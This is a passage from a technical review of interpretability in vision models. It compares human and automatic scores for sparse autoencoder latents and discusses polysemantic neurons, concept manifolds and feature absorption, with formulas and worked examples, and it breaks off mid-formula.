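To find out why the models differ, Colin and colleagues compared the interpretability scores with other properties of the six models. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports several of these properties for the same clicking experiment. The last two columns show how often a model agrees with people about which images in a set of three are most alike, where chance is 33%. Fine similarity concerns small visual differences, such as those between two kinds of butterfly, and coarse similarity concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

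| Model | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy | Fine similarity | Coarse similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

Accuracy did not significantly predict any of the interpretability scores. Neither did performance at outlining objects or at telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between performance at outlining objects and plausibility was −0.77, which just missed significance. Either a real trade-off or chance could easily produce such results.

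The strongest predictor was locality, meaning how far a latent's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the same formula they had used for the concentration of directions on neurons, now applied to the n pixels of a heatmap x:

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. The result doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so two active pixels at opposite corners give the same value as two neighbours.

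Models with more local latents scored higher on localizability (correlation 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). When a latent responds to half the scene rather than one small area, people have to guess what the active regions share. Agreement involves no heatmap of a new image and no crops, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the link. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, also scored much higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among individual neurons and found none. Locality may matter more for SAE latents than for neurons, or it may distinguish these six models without explaining why one unit is clearer than another.

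Coarse similarity also correlated with interpretability, but fine similarity did not. The Pearson correlation between coarse similarity and localizability was 0.84, which is statistically significant. The main paper calls this a rank correlation, but ranking the six models by the figures in the table gives 0.77, which is not significant. On a second set of coarse judgements, the correlations with the interpretability scores were between 0.6 and 0.71, also not significant. It is plausible that people find a feature easier to understand when it groups things as they do, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for locality.

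Changing a model gives better evidence than comparing existing ones. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same clicking task, with 119 participants, to test a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. Localizability was 86.8 for the fine-tuned model, about the same as for the supervised ViT-B in the other experiment, and 71.2 for the original. But the fine-tuned model was less accurate on ImageNet, at 77% compared with 84%.

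Surprisingly, the fine-tuning worked with fine similarity judgements, the kind that had not predicted interpretability among the six models. One possible reason is that those models hardly differ in fine similarity (83.5% to 87.8%), so a comparison among them could easily miss an effect. The fine-tuned model reached 95.5%. Another possibility is that the fine-tuning worked by making features more local. Colin and colleagues saw that the new features covered smaller areas and depended less on the surroundings, though they also looked less rich. Training a model for locality without human judgements would help to separate the two explanations.

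## Automatic scores for sparse autoencoders, and whether they can be trusted

Experiments with people are too slow to cover a whole sparse autoencoder (SAE). The 2023 comparison of nine vision models covered only 767 units, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Researchers have therefore developed scores that a computer can calculate for every latent. Each score is only as good as what it substitutes for human judgement, such as the similarity of image vectors, a language model's predictions or a dataset's annotations.

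### Image similarity instead of human judges

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task in which people choose which of two new images activates a unit strongly. They replaced the people with DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images, and s the average similarity between a new image and a set of reference images. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

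$$\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to the human results for 5% of the units. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

For individual units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. To test the score's predictions, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and gave them to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

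Because the score closely imitates this task, it has the same weaknesses. It covers only the images that activate a unit most and least, and the terms with E⁻ let the program answer by elimination, as people sometimes did.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried the same idea earlier with an older similarity measure, which matched people's judgments for the early layers of ResNet-50. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adds separate scores for how clear a unit's example images are, whether they contain several distinct meanings, and how much units duplicate one another. It also checks these scores in user studies.

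### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted a score that doesn't depend on choosing a number of top images. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. First, an image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns every probing image into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of images n and m. Next, the latent's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The score is then the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations a_n and a_m:

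$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

In a made-up example, two pictures show parrots, one shows a phone and one shows a ruler. The two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

| Unit | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Phone | Ruler | Divided by total weight | Divided by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrots only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
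| Parrots and phones | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The last column matters because the formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That version gives higher scores to units that are active on many images, so here it ranks the unit with two meanings first. But Pach and colleagues describe their score as a weighted average and report values up to 1.00, which the printed formula could not produce, so they probably divided by the total weight.

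To test the score against human judgement, 71 participants compared two sets of images at a time, each of which strongly activated a different unit, and chose the set that was more focused on a single thing. Three people answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50%. The 79.0% figure assumes that all differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. The score is therefore good at separating very clear units from very unclear ones, but a small difference in score is weak evidence that one unit is clearer than another.

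By this measure, SAE latents score much higher than a model's own neurons. In each of five layers of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents per image across a batch but let the number vary between images. When an SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, its best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73. With 64 times as many latents, the best scored 1.00.

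These figures describe only the best unit in each set. A latent that is active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent. Part of the gap between neurons and latents comes from sparsity. If a neuron's activations range from −5 to 5, the rescaling turns an activation of 0 into 0.5, so images that the neuron hardly responds to still get considerable weight. A latent's activation is exactly 0 on most images, so those images get no weight.

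Image similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether a latent has a single meaning. A latent that responds to anything striped might be active on images of zebras, shirts and awnings, whose DINOv2 vectors are probably not very similar. It would get a low score even though "striped" describes it accurately. A latent can also score high because its images look alike in a way that nobody can put into words.

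### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues, who had objected that researchers assume rather than test whether SAE directions match human concepts, adapted a score from research on language models. Their autointerpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written description of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the features of image patches.
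2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and have LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Take the ten images that activate a latent most. For five of them, give a language model the captions and the latent's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
4. Give the language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
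5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The language model, a version of Google's Gemma, does not receive the images themselves. In one example, its explanation was that a latent responded to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the activations. That score is high, but the explanation left out the blue sky with clouds in one of the squares the model had used in the third step, even though that square had an activation of 6, as high as that of a leaf.

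To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people the same two tasks, but with images instead of captions. The study used two latents, one for branches and one for water, and 20 test images. They excluded six images on which the latent was completely inactive, since a correlation can't be calculated for those. For each of the remaining 14, they measured how well people and the language model predicted the activations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

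This is weak support for the score. The interval is wide, and the correlation shows only that some images were easier than others for both people and the language model. The score is meant to rank latents, and two latents with clear meanings aren't enough to show whether people find a latent with a score of 0.5 easier to understand than one with 0.2. The language model also did better than people on both latents, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Chiaburu and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it also means that people may not be able to make the same predictions even when the score is high.

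The captions can introduce errors, because the language model can't recover a feature that LLaVA overlooks or describes wrongly. The fixed grid also cuts objects into pieces, and many of the resulting explanations were generic. Shuffling the captions at random lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry relevant information. But the score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, it was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma and 0.35 with a larger one. A low score may therefore reflect an unclear latent, a poor caption or a weak language model, and Chiaburu and colleagues say these causes can't be fully separated. They suggest that newer multimodal models could examine the images directly, without captions.

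### Why the two scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated both scores for three types of SAE, trained on three image encoders and three datasets. The third type, based on matching pursuit, picks the latent that best fits the features, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this 100 times on what remains. Each SAE had 12,288 latents. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

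| SAE | Active latents per patch | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The matching pursuit SAEs came first on one score and last on the other. Across all the SAEs, the two scores did not correlate, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction quality or with measures of the dictionary's geometry. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

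The monosemanticity column should be read with care, because it uses the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs. Under that formula, a latent that is fully active on 1% of the images and inactive on the rest can score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. In all nine combinations, the score followed the share of active latents, with ReLU first and matching pursuit last, so it probably measured activity more than meaning. The same effect could explain why DINOv2's original features, which are not sparse, scored higher on monosemanticity than the SAE's latents but lower on autointerpretability. The lack of correlation is therefore only weak evidence against the version of the score that Pach and colleagues compared with human judgement.

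The low autointerpretability of the TopK SAEs may not be typical either. These SAEs kept 20% of their latents active, so they used about 2,460 latents to describe a patch represented by at most 768 numbers. TopK SAEs in other studies often keep 32 or 64 latents active.

Even with a corrected formula, the two scores could legitimately disagree, because the monosemanticity score compares whole images while the autointerpretability score concerns where in an image a latent is active. For example, a latent for branches could be active in photographs of very different birds and landscapes, which would lower its monosemanticity score but not its autointerpretability score.

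### Matching latents to annotated attributes

Datasets in which people have marked what each image shows allow a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use photographs of birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of annotated objects. For each attribute, they look for latents that are active on the same images that carry the annotation. They record only whether a latent is active, not how strongly.

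One attribute may be spread over several latents, so they search for groups. If L is the set of images on which a latent is active and Y the set of images with the attribute, the match between them is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,|L\cap Y|}{|L|+\beta^2\,|Y|}$$

With β = 1, this is the F1 score. With β = 0.5, it matters more that the latent's images show the attribute than that the latent finds all of them, because other latents in the group can find the rest. The algorithm, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, works as follows:

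1. Choose the latent with the best match to the attribute's images.
2. Remove the images on which this latent is active from the list of images still to be found.
3. Choose the latent with the best match to the remaining images and add it to the group, which counts as active whenever any of its latents is active.
4. Stop when a new latent no longer improves the group's F1 score for the whole attribute, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

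Suppose that images 1 to 6 out of ten show a striped belly, and that an SAE has these three latents:

| Latent | Active on images | F1 | F with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4–7 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| C | 1–5 and 8–10 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

C has the highest F1 score of any single latent, but it is also active on three images without stripes. With β = 0.5, the algorithm first picks A, which is not active on images 4 to 6, and then adds B. Together, A and B are active on images 1 to 7, which gives an F1 score of 0.92. In the experiments, groups also consistently matched the attributes better than single latents.

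A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same search on an SAE with random weights and subtracted its average F1 score from the trained SAE's. The trained SAEs scored higher than the random ones but well below linear classifiers trained to predict each attribute directly from the image features. The image features therefore contain much information about the attributes that the SAEs do not separate into individual latents.

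The annotations limit this test. A latent gets no credit for a meaning that nobody annotated, and some apparent errors come from the annotations. The latents matched to orange upperparts, for instance, also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they detected the colour but not its location. Some images that activated the latents for a striped breast did show stripes, contrary to their annotations.

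### Editing one attribute at a time

A latent can match an attribute only because it responds to something else that usually appears with that attribute. One latent matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to create pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. The generator changed one property of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. The edits were not always clean, and in a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

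For each pair, the researchers check whether the group of latents matched to an attribute switches on or off. Let g be 1 if any latent in the group is active and 0 otherwise. The average change over all pairs is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\bigl[g(\text{edited}_p)-g(\text{original}_p)\bigr]$$

and the score, which they call TAPAScore, is Δ for the added attributes minus Δ for the removed ones. If the groups for added attributes switch on in 60% of the pairs and off in 10%, the first part is 0.5. If the groups for removed attributes switch off in 50% and on in 10%, the second part is −0.4, and the score is 0.9. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, the first part is 0.

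The edits should leave the groups for all other attributes unchanged, but on average these groups switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though 21% is a noticeable amount of change. Some of the switching may come from imperfect edits.

They then tested which scores distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. The matching score fell clearly for both, and the edit score dropped almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed. Another score, which measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after the SAE processes them, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

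This is a serious weakness in the monosemanticity score, at least for comparing whole SAEs. Pach and colleagues designed it for individual latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all of them, so a few hundred clear latents could barely change the average if thousands of others were unclear. If they used the printed formula, another explanation is that it depends heavily on activity, and a TopK SAE has the same number of active latents whether or not it is trained.

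The best dictionary size also depends on whether the edit score or the matching score is used. For birds and CLIP features, the matching score of TopK SAEs rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but their edit score peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. For scenes, the matching score generally rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the edit score declined for three of the four SAE types, while that of the Matryoshka SAE was highest at 2,048. In the larger dictionaries, then, many latents were active on the right images without responding to the attribute itself.

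Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this may not apply to SAEs trained on more data, because they trained each SAE only on a single dataset's training images. On the bird images, the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also became worse at reconstructing new images, a sign that they had too many latents for so few training images. The decline was weaker with DINOv2 features, and the edit score of Matryoshka SAEs on the bird images kept rising up to the largest size tested, 4,096 latents.

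### Partly random autoencoders

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one, SAEs trained with one part kept random. They also tested whether SAEs can find directions that are known in advance.

The second test used artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, which would normally count as fairly good. But the BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. (A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.)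 All four found mainly the most frequent directions, so an SAE with good reconstruction could still miss a concept that appears in few images.

When all directions were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200. The directions in this experiment were independent of each other, unlike real features, so these recovery rates don't apply directly to vision models. Still, the experiment shows that reconstruction quality can't show whether an SAE has found the right directions.

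The researchers then trained three kinds of partly random SAE on real activations. One had a frozen random decoder, so the latents' directions never changed. Another had a frozen random encoder, which largely fixed the inputs that activate each latent. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares a normally trained BatchTopK SAE with the best partly random one on each measure.

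| Measure | Trained | Best partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These tests used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, not vision models. The interpretability score resembles the one that Chiaburu and colleagues adapted. GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

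The differences are strikingly small, but these SAEs had learned more than the word "random" suggests. The soft-frozen version, which came closest on interpretability, had a freely trained encoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the interpretability score depends only on that. The decoder also had some freedom, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

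The results therefore suggest that a latent can respond to something recognisable even if its decoder direction is largely arbitrary. This matters for methods like Discover-then-Name, which name a latent by comparing its decoder direction with word vectors. A good score for the latent's activations would not show that its decoder direction is the right one to compare.

For vision, Korznikov and colleagues report only a visual comparison of images that activated latents of trained and random SAEs, at several levels of activation, in four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents in two of the layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and trained latents were not always clearly different from random ones. They present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

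### Evidence that trained latents are meaningful

Other results suggest that training does produce meaningful latents in vision models. The trained SAEs in Klotz and colleagues' study clearly beat untrained ones at matching human annotations and responding to edits. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found latents that correspond to broader categories than the ImageNet classes. They trained an SAE on every layer of DINOv2 and recorded which classes activated each latent. They then looked up the narrowest category in WordNet that includes all those classes, and calculated

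$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of classes that activate the latent}}{\text{number of ImageNet classes in the category}}$$

A latent that is active on five of the ten classes in a category has a coverage of 0.5. One stray class can reduce coverage almost to zero. For example, if a latent responds to every kind of whale and also to one kind of boat, coverage is measured over the narrowest category that includes them all, which is very broad.

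Despite this strictness, 479 latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's original features. In one late layer, 90 latents each completely covered a category of several classes, including whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. Neither the SAE nor DINOv2 was given these categories during training.

The 479 latents are only about 0.1% of the 491,520 across all layers, and some of them respond to a single class, which automatically gives a coverage of 1. The comparison with the original features is also somewhat unfair, because those features are seldom zero and so nearly every class probably activates them to some degree. An untrained but equally sparse SAE, like the one Klotz and colleagues used, would be a better baseline. Low coverage doesn't show that a latent is meaningless, however, because the latent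 may respond to a concept such as "striped" or "underwater", which isn't a category in WordNet.

Olson and colleagues also report that SAE latents help classifiers with unfamiliar kinds of images, but the results are mixed. With DINOv2, using latents instead of the original features raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on unusually difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. With a ResNet, the latents did worse than the original features on every test. Even consistent gains in accuracy would be weak evidence of what the latents mean, as with concept bottleneck models.

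Interventions provide a different kind of support. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into the CLIP encoder that supplies LLaVA with its image features, and set one latent to a chosen value in every patch. This could make LLaVA mention the latent's concept or leave it out, even though the language model and the question stayed the same. LLaVA therefore responds to the latent's direction in a way that fits its apparent meaning. However, the intervention is artificial, because an ordinary image would rarely activate one latent equally in every patch. It is therefore weaker evidence of how much LLaVA normally relies on that direction than of the effect the direction can have.

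## Units with several meanings, and meanings spread over several units

A label fits a unit badly when the unit responds to several unrelated concepts, because no single word covers them all. It also fits badly when several units share one concept, because each unit responds to only part of what the word names.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, makes neurons polysemantic as a side effect. For example, a layer with two neurons, whose values can be negative, can store three concepts by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

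| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Car | −0.77 | 0.64 |
| Flower | −0.17 | −0.98 |

Neuron 2 is positive for both cars and dogs only because the layer has fewer neurons than concepts. The next layer can still separate them. If it adds 0.94 times neuron 1 to 0.34 times neuron 2, the result is 1 for the dog and about −0.5 for the car and the flower. Replacing negative values with zero then gives an output that is positive only for the dog. The model therefore has a direction that means "dog", and neuron 2 is ambiguous only to someone who looks at it on its own.

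When a neuron has two meanings, the images that activate it most strongly can all show just one of them. Suppose the probing images include 500 of cars and 500 of dogs, each present to a degree between 0.6 and 1. Cars then give neuron 2 activations from 0.38 to 0.64, and dogs from 0.20 to 0.34, so the 500 strongest activations all come from cars. A method that looks at the top 10 or 100 images returns "car", and a person who checks the label against those images will agree with it, even though only half of the images that activate the neuron show a car.

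A longer label such as "car or dog" would cover both meanings. Linear Explanations was more accurate when it could combine several concepts per neuron in this way. *NeuronScope* (2026) does something similar for language models by sorting a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings and refining the explanation by checking it against the neuron's activations. Its explanations matched the activations better than those from methods that write an explanation in a single pass.

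### Polysemantic neurons in vision models

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody has found a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain the response. Such a feature could still exist, but a label like "cat" would be misleading either way.

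*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2013 in which individual neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites several later studies that found individual neurons responding to unrelated concepts. In the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, however, arbitrary directions matched far fewer human concepts than neurons did. How much easier neurons are to interpret than arbitrary directions probably depends on the network and the measure.

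Some neurons do seem to have one meaning. In *Curve Detectors*, researchers generated images that activate certain neurons as strongly as possible, and always got curves, even when they rewarded the algorithm for producing varied images. They consider this strong evidence against the neurons responding about equally to several different things. The test could still miss a weaker second meaning, like neuron 2's response to dogs.

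### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, tried to separate the meanings of a neuron by looking at what activates it from the layer below. Their assumption is that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons that compute it, and that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet. For each of the 100 images that most activate neuron k, they estimate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributes:

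$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here A is a neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much neuron k would change if neuron i changed slightly. They then group the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. They assign each new image to the virtual neuron whose cluster centre is closest to the image's contributions.

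Suppose a neuron's activation is twice that of a fur neuron plus twice that of a neuron for grids of lines. An image of a shaggy dog that activates only the fur neuron, at 3, produces an activation of 6, and so does an image of a maze that activates only the grid neuron, at 3. The contributions from the two inputs are (6, 0) for the dog and (0, 6) for the maze, so they make the images easy to separate even though the neuron's activation is the same for both.

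Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in a ResNet that responds to both dogs and mazes, and another that responds to both lipstick and boars. A third responds to white spots, whether on dark round objects or on birds' wings, and could be said to have a single meaning. Other neurons looked monosemantic, such as one for lines and one for the structure of coral.

The PURE paper judged clusters by comparing CLIP's vectors for the image regions that activate the neuron, which should be similar within a cluster and different between clusters. By this measure, PURE did better than an earlier method that clusters images by the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as clustering the regions directly with DINOv2. The earlier method was easily affected by other things in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, it treated two images as different because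 one showed an aeroplane and the other a boat.

The clustering can't show how many meanings a neuron has, because it produces as many clusters as the researcher requests. CLIP's vectors are an imperfect check because, like the monosemanticity score, they could make a neuron that responds only to stripes seem to have several meanings. PURE uses only the top 100 images, so it would miss the dogs in the neuron 2 example.

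### What sparse autoencoders leave mixed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should do better than neurons because they learn directions instead of relying on the neuron axes. In the example, an SAE with three latents could recover "dog", "car" and "flower" exactly. In comparisons using human judgments and automatic scores, learned directions were generally clearer than neurons, but many latents still respond to more than one thing.

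Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a classifier of 70 aircraft families and chose eight latents that were easy to interpret. Four of these still responded to several parts of an aircraft. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wing that cover the flap mechanism, but also to various parts of the fuselage. Another responded only on the Boeing 737, mainly to the rear landing gear and to a lesser extent to the engines. The SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the activations, so poor reconstruction does not explain the mixing. Part of it may come from the coarse 7 by 7 grid of image positions, where one position can cover several neighbouring parts.

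Training can even favour mixed latents. For example, an SAE might be trained on ten pictures: six of a dog on grass, two of a dog indoors and two of empty grass. "Dog" and "grass" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active per picture. With one latent for "dog" and one for "grass", the SAE misses one of the two concepts in each picture of a dog on grass, and the total squared error is 6. If the "grass" latent instead points halfway between the two concepts, the SAE reconstructs all eight dog pictures exactly, each picture of empty grass has a squared error of 0.5, and the total is 1.

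The mixed latent now activates at different strengths for different content, 1.41 for a dog on grass and 0.71 for empty grass. A label based on the pictures that activate it most strongly would be "dog on grass", which is wrong for the weaker ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses the general conflict between accurate reconstruction and latents that each represent one concept. For a given number of active latents, the dictionary with the best reconstruction may have latents that mix concepts.

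### Concepts that form curves

A concept may also need more than one direction to represent it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts whose values vary continuously and lie on a manifold, a curve or curved surface in activation space. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

Imagine a model that stores hue as a point on a circle of radius one. An SAE's activations can't be negative, but three latents at red, green and blue, 120 degrees apart, are enough to rebuild every point. These are the smallest activations that do so, which a trained encoder would only approximate:

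| Hue | Red latent | Green latent | Blue latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0°) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange (30°) | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Yellow (60°) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green (120°) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "red" latent is equally active for red and yellow, but it is most active for orange and, on the other side, for pink. Its top images would therefore suggest either two meanings or the wrong one. The three activations together determine the hue exactly, but no single one does.

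Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group S of latents rebuilds every point x on it to within a small error ε:

$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where z is a latent's activation and d its direction. The alternative is tiling, in which each latent responds to one stretch of the curve, for example one latent for orange and another for turquoise. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the latents for different stretches are almost never active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. Shattered latents may be easy to label, but nothing in the labels shows that orange lies between red and yellow.

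In artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best with about four active latents per input. Having fewer led to shattering, while having more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then examined five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. The SAEs mostly showed dilution, and needed far more latents per concept than the shape of the curve required. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

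Bhalla and colleagues did not test vision models, where the balance between capture and tiling may differ. Something like tiling does occur in vision, though. The neurons described in *Curve Detectors* each prefer curves at a particular angle and respond less as the curve turns away from it, so together they cover all angles. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues recommend checking which latents are active together and which exclude each other. Comparing the latents' directions worked poorly, because latents in the same group may point in quite different directions.

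### Several words for one unit, and one word for several units

Some redundancy comes from the vocabulary rather than the model. A latent that responds to spectacles could match "glasses" and "eyewear" about equally well, and the choice between them is mostly arbitrary. Such close matches were one reason latents failed Zaigrajew and colleagues' naming test. Merging the two words solves the problem without changing the model.

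Conversely, several units can get the same word for different reasons. One of Rao and colleagues' two "bridges" latents responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges, so the word was too broad for either. Two latents could also be true duplicates, active on the same pictures and pointing in nearly the same direction. Or the shared word may be meaningless, as it probably was for the many "fishing" neurons in the satellite classifier. The label alone does not distinguish these cases, but comparing the units' activations on the same images helps.

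### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the division of one concept among several latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a broad latent in a smaller SAE becoming several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Sharma's aircraft SAE appears to show splitting, with one latent for the windows of business jets and another for the windows of airliners. Sharma trained only one SAE, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have had a single latent for both.

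Splitting does little harm if a general latent remains active alongside the specific ones. In feature absorption, it does not. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "bird" and one for "penguin". The activation vector of a penguin picture is the "bird" direction plus a perpendicular direction for what is special about penguins, both of length one. The SAE can use both latents, or it can build part of "bird" into the direction of the "penguin" latent. If δ is the share of "bird" that the "penguin" latent absorbs, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation is

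$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

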